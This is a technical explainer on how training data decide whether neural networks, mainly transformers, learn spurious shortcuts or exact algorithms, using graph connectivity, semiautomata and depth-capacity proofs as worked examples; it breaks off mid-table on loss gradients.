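# Shortcut or algorithm: how training data decide which mechanism a neural network learns

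## What separates a shortcut from an algorithm

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on most training examples without computing what the task asks for, and that fails on other valid inputs. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them. An algorithmic solution is a learned procedure that gives the right answer on every valid input up to a stated size or number of steps, as long multiplication does for any two three-digit numbers. A neural network can learn either, and the two can look identical on examples like those in its training data. Which one it learns depends largely on the make-up of that data.

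### How a network fits its examples

A neural network is a formula with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input coded as numbers and returns an output, such as a yes or no, or a probability for each possible next word. Training usually starts from random parameters. A program runs a batch of examples through the network and measures the error of the outputs as a single number, the loss. It then works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats, perhaps a million times. This procedure, called gradient descent, adjusts the parameters only to reduce the loss, regardless of how the network gets its answers.

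The network computes in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design used in today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (chunks of text, or the nodes of a graph) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) explains that every layer has two parts. The first, attention, adds to each token's vector a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. The second is a small network that processes each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, so a transformer with few layers can move it only a few times.

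Training data constrain only a small part of a modern network's freedom. Traditional statistics would predict that such networks generalise poorly, but they often generalise well, which *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) lists among the field's open puzzles. The remaining freedom also means that many different functions fit the same sample.

Suppose a toy network computes w₁a + w₂b, where a and b are inputs and w₁ and w₂ are parameters. It is trained on two examples: a = b = 1 with target 1, and a = b = 2 with target 2. Any parameters with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit both examples perfectly, including one choice that uses only a and another that uses only b. These solutions can give any output for a = 1, b = 0, and the training examples don't show which is correct. Gradient descent started from zero moves both parameters by equal amounts and stops at w₁ = w₂ = ½. If b had been recorded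 on a scale that doubled all its values, training would have stopped at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4, also with zero loss, but b would have contributed four fifths of every training answer.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this condition underspecification and compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. They looked for it in working systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. In one form of the test, they retrained a system and changed only the random seed, which sets things like the starting parameters. The retrained copies scored about the same on ordinary test data, but their scores varied on specially designed stress tests. The observation that many models can fit the same data equally well is older than deep learning. *Certifying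 Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) traces its name, the "Rashomon effect", to a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman.

D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from cases where a misleading cue improves predictions on the training data. For example, surgeons' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions record a doctor's judgement that may not be recoverable from the rest of the image, so the best possible predictor on that data has to use them. When the problem is underspecification, a good rule would score just as well as the bad one, but training may still miss it. Both problems come up in the study of algorithms, and they call for different remedies.

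### Stars, moons and the history of the term

Discussions of shortcuts usually start with *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped scattered failures together as examples of shortcut learning. One was a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

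In their own, much simpler demonstration, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: use the shape, use the location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned location. It did very well on new pictures made the same way, but did no better than random guessing when the researchers broke the link between location and shape.

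Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible rules by how far each one gets:

- A rule such as "star if there is any white pixel" fails on the training pictures themselves.
- An overfitted rule fits the training pictures and fails on fresh ones from the same source.
- A shortcut passes on fresh pictures from the same source and fails once the source changes.
- The intended solution, here the shape, passes there too.

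The technical term for the "source" is the training distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which different kinds of example appear in training. If later inputs follow a different distribution, the difference is called a distribution shift and those inputs are called out-of-distribution.

A memorised answer is a stored reply to one particular training input. Geirhos and colleagues treat a pupil who learns a history chapter by rote, and beats a classmate who understands it, as a human case of shortcut learning. For neural networks it is useful to distinguish memorisation from shortcuts, because they fail on different inputs. Testing on new examples from the training distribution reveals memorisation, provided the examples do not repeat the training set, but it does not detect shortcuts.

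The distinction between a shortcut and an algorithm is less clear for tiny tasks. There are only 64 possible graphs on four labelled nodes, and a network that had stored all 64 answers would never be wrong. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, point out that for inputs of fixed length, a shallow network that stores every answer always exists in principle but must be exceptionally wide.

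One weakness of the star-and-moon account is that it relies on an "intended" solution, which Geirhos and colleagues concede depends on the observer. People expect the network to classify by shape, but nothing in the pictures makes shape the correct answer and location the wrong one. Tasks with an exact definition remove that difficulty, which is a good reason to study shortcuts on graphs and arithmetic before photographs.

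### Two triangles and a path

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are linked. Two nodes are connected if a chain of links leads from one to the other. The task is to decide whether two given nodes in a graph are connected. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) chose this task for *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* because it has both an exact algorithm and a plausible shortcut.

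The algorithm uses a table A with a row and a column for each node. The entry in row i, column j is 1 if nodes i and j are linked or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. The matrix product of k copies of A is Aᵏ, whose entry for i and j is the number of k-step walks from i to j, where a step may stay at the same node. In a graph with n nodes, i and j are connected by a path exactly when their entry in Aⁿ is above zero.

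The rival rule multiplies the number of links at one node by the number at the other and answers yes if the product is at least 3. (Ye and colleagues also count one link from each node to itself, which changes the numbers but not the idea.) The rule is a global shortcut, meaning that it uses summary statistics of the whole input instead of its step-by-step structure, and so it never follows a link. It also takes a transformer very little computation, because adding up a row of the table takes one operation, while following a path takes several in sequence.

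We can try both on two graphs with six nodes each. One is two separate triangles, so every node has two links. The other is a path, with all six nodes in a row, so the two end nodes have one link each and the four inner nodes have two. Each graph has 15 pairs of nodes.

| Graph | Pair of nodes | Number of pairs | Product of link counts | Link-counting rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
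| Two triangles | In the same triangle | 6 | 2 × 2 = 4 | yes | yes |
| Two triangles | In different triangles | 9 | 2 × 2 = 4 | yes | no |
| Path | Two inner nodes | 6 | 2 × 2 = 4 | yes | yes |
| Path | An end and an inner node | 8 | 1 × 2 = 2 | no | yes |
| Path | The two ends | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | no | yes |

The rule gets 9 of 15 pairs wrong in each graph. In the triangles, it classifies nodes from different triangles as connected. In the path, it makes the opposite error, classifying the two ends as disconnected from each other and even an end as disconnected from its neighbor. No threshold works for both graphs, because pairs with a product of 4 are connected within a triangle but disconnected across triangles.

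Matrix powers do distinguish these two cases. The entry for the two ends of the path is 0 in A through A⁴ and 1 in A⁵, because exactly one five-step walk joins them. The entry for two nodes in different triangles is 0 in every power, because no walk connects them.

### Why the wrong rule does well on random graphs

The link-counting rule does badly in that table, but two triangles and a six-node path are unusual graphs. Researchers commonly train on Erdős–Rényi random graphs, in which every possible link is present with the same probability, independently of the others. Once the nodes average more than one link each, a large graph of this type typically has one big connected piece and some small fragments, many of them single nodes. The more links a node has, the more likely it is to belong to the big piece, so link counts help predict which nodes are connected, as long as the graphs are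 of this type.

A rough calculation for large graphs with an average of three links per node shows how accurate the rule can be. About 94% of the nodes lie in the largest connected piece, and 5% have no links at all. The rule with threshold 3 is right on about 91% of pairs, but answering yes every time would already be right on 88%. If the threshold is lowered to 1, so that the rule answers yes whenever both nodes have any link, it is right on about 98% of pairs. This version gets every pair right in the six-node path, but it still gets 9 of the 15 pairs wrong in the two triangles. Tuning the threshold to the training distribution can therefore make the rule very accurate there, even though the rule never checks whether a path connects the two nodes.

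Ye and colleagues found the corresponding failure in trained networks. They trained two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs with link probability 0.08, and counted a graph as correct only if the network got every pair right. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains or two separate cliques (groups in which every node links to every other).

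A rule that only counts links could not have produced the first of those results, because at that density it would misjudge a fair share of pairs and get hardly any graph entirely right. The networks must have been doing something better than link counting but worse than the algorithm. The mathematical analysis by Ye and colleagues, which uses a simplified transformer, suggests a mixture in which one part of the parameters multiplies the table by itself, another works from link counts, and training can strengthen both. It is therefore safer to ask how much of each a network contains than which one it has. A trained network's mechanism is the computation it performs, as opposed to the answers it gives, and identifying it takes more than a test score.

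More data of the same kind might not have helped. Each training run used a billion graphs without repeats, but there are more than 10⁵⁷ possible graphs on 20 labelled nodes, so each run covered fewer than one in 10⁴⁸ of them. The network's output on the rest depends on which function it learned from the sample.

### Putting the distinction into a formula

There is no generally accepted formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, describe three in use. The first, following Geirhos and colleagues, identifies shortcuts by their failure under distribution shift. The second counts a cue as a shortcut if its correlation with the answer is not causal. The third identifies shortcuts by their fragility under small, deliberately chosen changes to the input.

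A compact recent version splits the input into a core feature and a spurious feature. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, require two things, where y is the correct answer:

- in training, P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core);
- in later use, P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core).

Shortcut learning means that a predictor relies on a spurious feature, one that adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature gives during training, but adds none afterwards. One example is a model that predicts which of two search algorithms will do better on a problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching those values without reordering them doesn't affect how the algorithms behave. But stretching did change the model's predictions, and the share of variation the model explained fell from 0.85 to 0.23.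 This was below the 0.45 explained by a model that used only features unaffected by stretching.

The definition fits the pneumonia detector well but connectivity badly. If the core feature is "a path exists", it completely determines the answer, so link counts add no information, even in training. Under the definition, the link-counting rule therefore uses no spurious feature. One repair is to limit the core feature to what the network can compute, such as whether a path of at most a given length exists. Link counts then add information in training about pairs that are further apart.

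Li and colleagues take another route, which handles exact tasks directly. They compare two features on pairs of inputs where the features conflict. When one of the two is the core feature, their measure of "shortcut bias" reduces to the average of two error rates:

- how often the network gives the same output when the correct answers differ and the shortcut feature is the same;
- how often it gives different outputs when the correct answers are the same and the shortcut feature differs.

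A test of the first kind consists of two nodes in one triangle and two nodes in different triangles, while a test of the second kind consists of two nodes in one triangle and the two ends of the path. A pure link-counter scores 1 on this measure, the exact algorithm scores 0, and mixtures score in between. However, the definition is broad. Li and colleagues prove that any classifier whose accuracy is strictly between zero and one has some shortcut feature in their sense. They describe shortcuts as easy to learn, but the formula does not check for this, so it also counts errors that don't come from an easily learned rule.

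Liu and colleagues also use "shortcut" in a different sense, for an exact computation that a network carries out in far fewer layers than the task has steps. Suppose a light is off and its switch is flicked a thousand times. One can find whether the light ends up on by following the flicks in order, or by counting them and checking whether the total is odd. Counting is a shortcut in their sense and an algorithmic solution in the sense used here, although the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues obtained by training were brittle on unfamiliar inputs.

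### What decides between them

A network tends to learn an easy rule first, and it sometimes keeps relying on that rule as training continues. Li and colleagues trained a network to sort handwritten digits into low and high, with colour as a misleading extra cue. The network picked up colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit only later. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves the opposite outcome for a task where the real signal is whether exactly one of two conditions holds. In that task, a spurious feature competes with the real signal during training and eventually suppresses it.

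Geirhos and colleagues name four influences on what a network learns: its architecture, its training data, the loss, and the optimisation method. Architecture can rule out a shortcut. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have used location to tell the stars from the moons. Usually, though, the network could learn either the shortcut or the algorithm, and the question is what decides which one it learns when both fit the training data, or nearly do.

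Both the shortcut and the algorithm can make mistakes on the training data. A link-counting rule makes a few mistakes on random graphs, and those mistakes push training away from it. A network with too few layers to follow a long path will miss some connected pairs, however well it has learned to multiply the table, and the link-counting rule can have a lower loss on those pairs.

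## How many reasoning steps a network of fixed depth can carry out

Whether an example is hard depends on the network. The two ends of the six-node path in the previous section are five links apart. A one-layer transformer of the kind described below cannot reliably detect that they are connected, but a two-layer one can. In an eleven-node path, the ends are ten links apart, and two layers are no longer enough.

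A network's capacity is the largest number of reasoning steps that a network of its depth can carry out correctly on every input. In the connectivity task, each link along a path is a step, so a graph requires as many steps as its diameter, which is the largest number of links on the shortest path between any two connected nodes. A graph is within capacity if its diameter is at most the network's capacity, and beyond capacity otherwise. The number of nodes matters much less, since a clique of a thousand nodes has diameter 1 while a chain of ten nodes has diameter 9.

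### How one layer triples the reach

Ye and colleagues derived the capacity for their simplified transformer, the Disentangled Transformer. An ordinary transformer layer adds its output to each token's vector. This version appends the output instead, so earlier results stay intact and each layer's contribution is visible.

Each node of the graph is one token. Its starting vector consists of two rows laid end to end: its row in the identity matrix I, which marks only the node itself, and its row in the table A, which marks the node and its neighbours. Stacking the vectors of all n nodes gives the starting state h₀ = [I, A]. Since I = A⁰ and A = A¹, the input holds powers 0 and 1 of A. One layer of attention then computes

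Attn(h) = (1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) · h

where W holds the layer's parameters, hᵀ is h with rows and columns swapped, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The state h appears three times in this product. Suppose W is the identity matrix, so that it drops out. Nothing in the product is negative, so ReLU has no effect either. Links run both ways, so A equals its own transpose, and the product works out as follows:

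- h₀h₀ᵀ = I + A²
- (h₀h₀ᵀ)h₀ = [I + A², A + A³]

After one layer, the state therefore holds powers of A up to the third. The second layer multiplies three copies of this state, so it reaches A³ · A³ · A³ = A⁹. A third layer reaches A²⁷, and L layers reach A to the power 3ᴸ. Finally, the network adds up all the blocks, giving a sum of the powers from 0 to 3ᴸ, each with a positive coefficient. It outputs "connected" for two nodes if their entry in this sum is above zero.

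That answer is right whenever the graph is within capacity. Each entry of Aᵏ counts the k-step walks between two nodes. Since a walk may stay at a node for a step, the entry is above zero exactly when a path of at most k links joins the two nodes.

To see why the reach triples, suppose each node's vector lists all the nodes within m links of it. The product hhᵀ is positive for each pair of nodes whose lists overlap, which happens when the nodes are at most 2m links apart. The last multiplication then adds to each node's list the lists of all the nodes it matched. Those lists extend another m links, so the new list covers 3m. In a graph neural network, an older design in which nodes receive information only from their neighbours, the reach grows by only one link per layer.

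On the six-node path, the one-layer version gives 1/6 for two nodes three links apart and exactly 0 for two nodes four links apart. Any output above zero counts as a yes, however small. For example, two layers with these simple weights give 1/160,000 for the ends of a ten-node chain in a 20-node graph. Training can make such outputs larger by increasing the weights, but scaling cannot make a zero entry positive.

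### Why the reach stops there

Ye and colleagues also proved that no choice of non-negative weights can do better if the graphs have enough nodes. For two layers, 23 nodes are enough.

Suppose first that, on some graph, some layer of the network gives a positive score to a pair of nodes in separate pieces. With non-negative weights, later layers can add to that score but never cancel it, so the network wrongly outputs yes for that pair. The score depends on at most 12 nodes. Keeping those nodes as they are and arranging the other 11 in a chain, whose ends are ten links apart, gives a graph of diameter 10 on which the network is wrong.

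If instead no such false score ever occurs, scores are positive only where a path exists, and the reach at most triples with each layer, to at most nine links after two layers. The network then outputs zero for the ends of a ten-link chain, wrongly indicating that no path connects them. Either way, the network fails on some graph of diameter 10. By the same reasoning, a network with L layers fails on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1.

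The proof assumes non-negative weights. A network with weights of both signs could cancel false scores, so the proof does not rule out that it could handle longer distances. Ye and colleagues did not impose the restriction in their experiments. They trained two-layer models on random 24-node graphs and three-layer models on random 64-node graphs, then measured accuracy on new graphs by the distance between nodes. The two-layer models were over 99% accurate on connected pairs up to 9 links apart and the three-layer models on pairs up to 27 links apart, but neither was reliable beyond its limit. A standard two-layer transformer had the same 9-link limit.

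High accuracy at short distances is weak evidence that these networks multiply matrices, because link counts also help on random graphs. The distance at which accuracy drops is better evidence, because counting links alone would not explain why the drop comes at 9 with two layers and at 27 with three.

An exact limit such as 3ᴸ is also more useful than the usual kind of result about depth, because it determines which graphs in a particular training set are too hard for a particular network. According to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a number of layers growing like log n is necessary and sufficient for connectivity on graphs with n nodes. That result describes only how depth must grow as graphs get larger.

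### Regrouping a thousand steps into ten

Matrix powering is one case of a more general trick, which Liu and colleagues studied in 2022 for machines called semiautomata. A semiautomaton has a finite set of states, and a fixed rule determines its next state from only its current state and the next input. The light and switch from the previous section form a two-state semiautomaton.

A richer example is a ball hidden under one of five cups while someone repeatedly rearranges the cups. The obvious method is to follow the ball through one rearrangement at a time, which would take a transformer one layer per rearrangement. Another method is to combine the rearrangements before locating the ball. The first round combines the first rearrangement with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. The next round combines these pairs into fours, and the one after that combines the fours into eights.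 After ten rounds, a single rearrangement has the same effect as 1,024 of the original ones, and applying it to the ball's starting position gives its final position. One layer can do a whole round in parallel because the combinations within a round don't depend on each other.

Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can exactly compute the states of any semiautomaton over T inputs, using a number of layers that grows like log T and a width that depends on the number of states but not on T.

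Some machines need even less depth. One layer is enough for the light switch, because attention can add up all the flicks at once. Two layers are enough for a walker in a corridor who moves left or right and stops at the walls, however long the corridor and the walk. More generally, by the Krohn–Rhodes theorem in algebra, any semiautomaton can be broken into simple parts. Liu and colleagues showed that if the parts are only counters that wrap around and memory cells that can be overwritten, a fixed number of layers is enough for any T, although the width can be enormous.

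Rearrangements of four cups are among these easier cases, but rearrangements of five are not. With five cups, the depth has to grow with T unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, which most theorists believe they are not.

These are proofs that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds such weights, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. The networks saw at most a million sequences, a negligible fraction of those possible, so they could not have memorised the answers. For every semiautomaton, including the one that tracks rearrangements of five objects, some network got more than 99% of the answers right on new sequences of the same kind. More complex semiautomata needed more layers, in line with the theory. However, these figures are for the best of 20 runs, and training was unstable,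 so accuracy sometimes fell as training continued.

The solutions were also brittle. Liu and colleagues trained networks to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, on sequences in which 1s and 0s were equally likely. Accuracy fell as the share of 1s in the test sequences moved away from one half. It also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Varying the position labels during training reduced this drop but did not eliminate it. A recurrent network, which processes the inputs one at a time and updates a stored state, kept perfect accuracy in all these tests.

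Liu and colleagues suggest that attention adds up the 1s and the small network after it looks up whether the total is odd. In a sequence of 100 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the total falls between 35 and 65 more than 99% of the time, so at the end of a full sequence the lookup has had almost no training on totals like 10 or 90. Accuracy in their experiments depended on the number of 1s in the sequence, which fits this explanation.

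### Whether regrouping counts as a shortcut

Counting the flicks of the switch and the exact constructions in Liu and colleagues' proofs are both shortcuts as that paper defines them, but this report classes them as algorithmic solutions. A solution can be algorithmic without following the steps in order. Otherwise the matrix powering of Ye and colleagues would also count as a shortcut, because it never follows a path one link at a time.

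A trained network that fails on a sequence of 100 inputs with ninety 1s has not learned an algorithmic solution, because that sequence is a valid input of the trained length. But it is also very different from a network that counts links. Adding up the 1s and checking whether the total is odd is a correct method, and the network has learned it incompletely, with gaps in the lookup where training examples were rare. Examples with unusual totals could in principle fill those gaps. More graphs would not repair a link-counting rule in the same way, because link counts do not determine the answer.

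In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, since both do well on the training distribution and fail when the distribution shifts. Liu and colleagues also say that a partly learned regrouping can behave like a statistical shortcut, because it relies on an intermediate quantity, such as a running total, that the training data cover unevenly.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

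Ye and colleagues' networks failed on the two separate ten-node chains even though these have diameter 9, which is within the capacity of two layers. Ye and colleagues trace the failure to beyond-capacity graphs in the training data, but networks in general can fail to learn functions they are deep enough to compute. A function is expressible by a network if some setting of the parameters computes it. It is learnable if gradient descent finds such a setting from a random start, with a feasible amount of data and time. Proofs about depth mostly concern expressibility.

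Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers on 19 tasks and compared the results with seven theories of what transformers can do. One theory classifies a task as easy if it belongs to TC⁰, the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when their gates can compare a weighted sum with a threshold. It classifies two of the tasks as hard, both of which involve deciding whether a path exists in a graph, and the networks failed at both. It classifies the other 17 as easy, but the networks learned only 8 of them.

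One of the failures involved chains of lookups, in which the result of one lookup determines where to look next. The networks learned a single lookup but not two or three in a row, although all three versions are easy according to five of the six theories that apply to the task. The experiments were fairly small, with at most 65,536 distinct training examples per run, compared with the billion graphs that Ye and colleagues used. Some of the failures might disappear with more data.

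Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved a large gap between the two properties in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. In their task, an item passes through k pairs of rearrangements. One rearrangement in each pair is part of the input, while the other is hidden and stays the same in all examples, so the network has to learn it. Similarly, a reader who is told that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday can work out when John plays only by knowing that quarterback is a position in football, which the text doesn't state.

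With regrouping, log₂ k + 1 layers are enough to express this task, which means four layers for k = 8. Learning it from examples that all have the full k steps is harder. Suppose a network has learned seven of the eight hidden rearrangements but sends every item to the wrong place in the last one. Its predictions are then no better than guesses, so the loss does not reflect the seven it got right.

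Wang and colleagues proved a theorem about this kind of difficulty for statistical-query learners, which receive only approximate averages over the training distribution. With N items, such a learner needs either a number of queries that grows exponentially with k, at least like N to a power proportional to k, or averages with a correspondingly tiny error. Gradient descent also works with averages over examples, so the theorem is a good guide to its behaviour, though not a strict proof for every way of running it. Wang and colleagues also proved that the difficulty disappears when the training data include shorter versions of the task.

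### When no small part of the input gives a clue

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to recognise tasks that a transformer can express but that are hard to learn. The measure is the smallest number of input tokens one must see together to predict the answer even slightly better than chance.

The main example is the cycle task. The input is a list of links among 2n nodes, which form either two separate rings of n nodes or a single ring of 2n. The network has to decide whether two given nodes are connected. In the single ring, these nodes are always n links apart. Every node has two links in both cases, so counting links doesn't help. Looking at smaller pieces of the graph doesn't help either. With n = 4, the graph is either two squares or an octagon, and any three links look the same in both, so it takes four links to identify a square.

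Abbe and colleagues define the globality degree of a task as the smallest k for which some set S of k input positions satisfies

I(X[S], P; Y) ≥ 1/nᶜ for some constant c.

Here Y is the answer, X[S] is the tokens at those positions, and P records how often each token occurs in the whole input. The mutual information I measures how much the tokens and the counts together reveal about the answer. The right-hand side allows this information to be very small, as long as it does not shrink too fast as n grows. For the cycle task, the globality degree is at least n.

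In Abbe and colleagues' experiments, the number of training steps needed to learn the cycle task rose roughly exponentially with n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn it for n = 7 within 100,000 steps of 512 new graphs each. Yet the distance is only seven links, which two layers of Ye and colleagues' network can cover. The comparison is inexact, because Ye and colleagues' network receives the graph as a table with one row per node, while Abbe and colleagues' has to assemble it from a list of links. But it suggests that a network can have enough layers for a task and still fail to learn it, even on a graph with 14 nodes.

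Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task exactly when its globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove one direction for a variant of the cycle task, in which the graph is either one large ring or three smaller ones. The proof assumes random starting weights, random position labels, attention in both directions and gradients averaged over the whole training distribution.

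Low globality does not guarantee that training will find the algorithm, because the weak clue may be a shortcut. In another experiment, Abbe and colleagues placed 24 one-way links at random among 24 nodes and trained a transformer to tell whether one node led to another. Its accuracy exceeded 80% after about 2,000 training steps, and they found evidence that it was relying on link counts. The cycle task removes the easy partial success that random graphs allow, but it does not make the algorithm easier to find.

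The measure also misses some difficult tasks. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that it gives a low score to parity, the task of deciding whether an input contains an odd number of 1s. The score is low because the token counts P determine the answer without information about any particular position. But when Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on parity, the networks failed to fit even their training examples.

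Liu and colleagues did get transformers to learn parity on sequences of 100 inputs. One likely reason is that they gave their networks the correct state after every input, so each training sequence also included the parity of its first two inputs, its first three, and so on. Networks with the same kind of architecture can therefore learn a function or fail to learn it, depending on which answers they get in training.

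### Reaching further by writing steps down

These limits apply to a single pass through the network. A language model can write out intermediate results and read them back in, which gives it another pass for every token it writes. The extra passes change what it can learn as well as what it can compute. In the cycle task, a model that writes down the nodes it visits only has to find the next node at each step. Abbe and colleagues showed that this lowers the globality degree to 3, and their transformers learned the task easily when they wrote out these steps.

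Models trained to write out their steps did not always generalise to longer paths. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on 24-node graphs that required six steps, and it failed on graphs of the same size that required twelve. It succeeded once they changed the format so that each new step depended only on the question and the previous step.

Depth still matters for a model that writes its steps, because it limits how far ahead the model can check before each move. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, worked out how this lookahead grows. Their model uses depth-first search to look for a path through a graph with one-way links. It moves to an unvisited node if it can, backs up if it cannot, and writes down every move.

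Two layers are enough for this basic search. The input lists each link as two tokens, its start followed by its end. The first layer copies each token onto the next, so the token for a link's end also carries its start. In the second layer, one attention head finds the links that leave the current node and gives a high score to unvisited nodes at their ends. Another head gives a lower score to the node the search came from, so the model backs up only when nothing new is available. A single layer would need a much larger attention mechanism, because on a graph with N nodes it may have to deliver on the order of N² bits to one position. With two layers, about N log N bits per layer are enough.

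With more layers, the model can check whether a possible next node leads to the target within a certain distance. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead. In their construction, the model stores with each link the set of nodes reachable from its two ends. For each set, an added layer looks up the sets of all the nodes in it and merges them, which doubles the distance covered.

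The table compares three constructions. In each, the number of reasoning steps a network can carry out grows exponentially with its depth, but that number also depends on the task and the form of the input.

| Layers | Connectivity from a table of links (Ye and colleagues) | Composing pairs of rearrangements (Wang and colleagues) | Lookahead in a one-way graph (Ma and Sojoudi) |
|---|---|---|---|
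| 2 | 9 links | 2 pairs | basic search only |
| 3 | 27 links | 4 pairs | 2 steps |
| 4 | 81 links | 8 pairs | 3 steps |
| 5 | 243 links | 16 pairs | 5 steps |
| 6 | 729 links | 32 pairs | 9 steps |

The tripling in Ye and colleagues' network depends on links that run both ways. In such graphs, two nodes that can both reach a third are connected to each other. With one-way links they may not be, so an overlap between two nodes' lists of reachable nodes does not prove that a path exists between them. A model can still go from a node to everything on its list and then to everything on those nodes' lists, which doubles the reach.

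Ma and Sojoudi also proved that gradient descent can learn the basic two-layer search if the first layer is fixed in advance and only the parameters that determine where the second layer attends are trained. The training data were a single small graph, with its nodes relabelled in every possible way, and correct search moves. The trained model's error then approaches zero on every graph with the same number of nodes. In their test on 300 random 16-node graphs, the model eventually chose a correct move in all 64,325 search positions. For the deeper networks, they proved only that suitable weights exist, so it remains open whether training would find the longer lookahead.

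## Why examples too hard for the network favour a global shortcut

The two-layer networks that were almost perfect on random graphs failed on pairs of ten-node chains, which are just within their capacity, and on pairs of ten-node cliques, which need only one step. Ye and colleagues then tried a wide range of training settings and added layers, but every network still failed.

Ye and colleagues attribute the shortcut to random training graphs in which some connected nodes are too far apart for the network to link by following edges. Only a global shortcut can lower the loss on those pairs, so training strengthens it. The shortcut then makes the network predict false connections in other graphs, including ones it could have handled correctly. To express this mathematically, Ye and colleagues first had to find the shortcut and the algorithm in the network's weights.

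### Separating the two mechanisms in the weights

A layer of the simplified transformer compares the vectors of two nodes through its weight matrix W. Each starting vector has two halves, a row of the identity matrix I and a row of the table of links A. In the first layer, W therefore has four blocks, one for each pairing of a half of one vector with a half of the other. Each block has a row and a column for every node.

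The analysis rests on a symmetry assumption. Node numbers are arbitrary labels, so renumbering the nodes of a graph should renumber the answers and change nothing else. Ye and colleagues assume that every layer has this property. A renumbering can turn any node into any other node, so all the diagonal entries of a block must be equal. It can also turn any pair of different nodes into any other such pair, so all the off-diagonal entries must be equal too. Each block is therefore a multiple of I plus a multiple of J, the matrix with a 1 in every position. The whole layer becomes

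W = a⊗I + b⊗J

where a and b are small matrices with one number per block, and ⊗ means that each of those numbers multiplies a full copy of I or J. (Ye and colleagues write the two terms as A⊗I and B⊗J, but A already stands for the table of links here.) For a one-layer network on eight nodes, this reduces 256 weights to eight numbers.

The block that compares one node's links with another's shows what each term does:

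- The I term produces A·I·A = A². Its entry for two nodes is above zero only if a path of at most two links joins them.
- The J term produces A·J·A = ddᵀ, where d lists every node's number of links, counting one link from each node to itself. Its entry for nodes i and j is dᵢ × dⱼ.

The J term thus implements the link-counting rule from the start of this report in an attention layer. It gives a positive score to every pair of nodes in every graph, whether or not the two nodes are connected. The rest of the layer extends the I term's reach to three links and turns the J term into a slightly more complex product of link counts. From here on, we call a⊗I the edge-following part of the weights and b⊗J the link-counting part.

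Random starting weights don't have this symmetry, but Ye and colleagues found that training can bring them close to it. Their networks with one, two and three layers all approached the symmetric form without having it imposed, and a standard two-layer transformer also became nearly symmetric. They also proved that the average gradient preserves the form once the weights have it, because every numbering of the nodes is equally likely in random graphs. Ma and Sojoudi use the same kind of symmetry in their proof about graph search, where training data that include every renumbering of a graph keep the weights within a small family.

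The two parts also cannot both work fully in the same network. Ye and colleagues proved that if a network with non-negative weights treats all node numberings alike and finds exactly the connections within its capacity, link counting in its comparisons between nodes cannot affect the output. If it did, the network would report a connection between nodes in separate pieces of some graph.

### The force from a single pair of nodes

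Training changes the weights through the scores of individual pairs. Let Z be the network's score for a pair, and let R be 1 if the nodes are connected and 0 if they are not. Ye and colleagues convert the score into a probability of connection, φ(Z) = 1 − exp(−αZ), where α is a positive constant. The usual loss for yes-or-no predictions then has the gradient

∂loss/∂Z = α(1 − R/φ(Z))

A negative gradient means that raising the score lowers the loss. With α = 1, a connected pair with a score of 0.01 has a probability of 0.00995, so its gradient is 1 − 1/0.00995, or about −99.5, and training pushes the score up. For a disconnected pair, R is 0, so the gradient is 1 whatever the score, and training pushes the score down.

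| Score Z | Probability of connection | Upward pull if connected | Downward push if disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 99.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9.5 | 1 |
| 0.69 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 1 |

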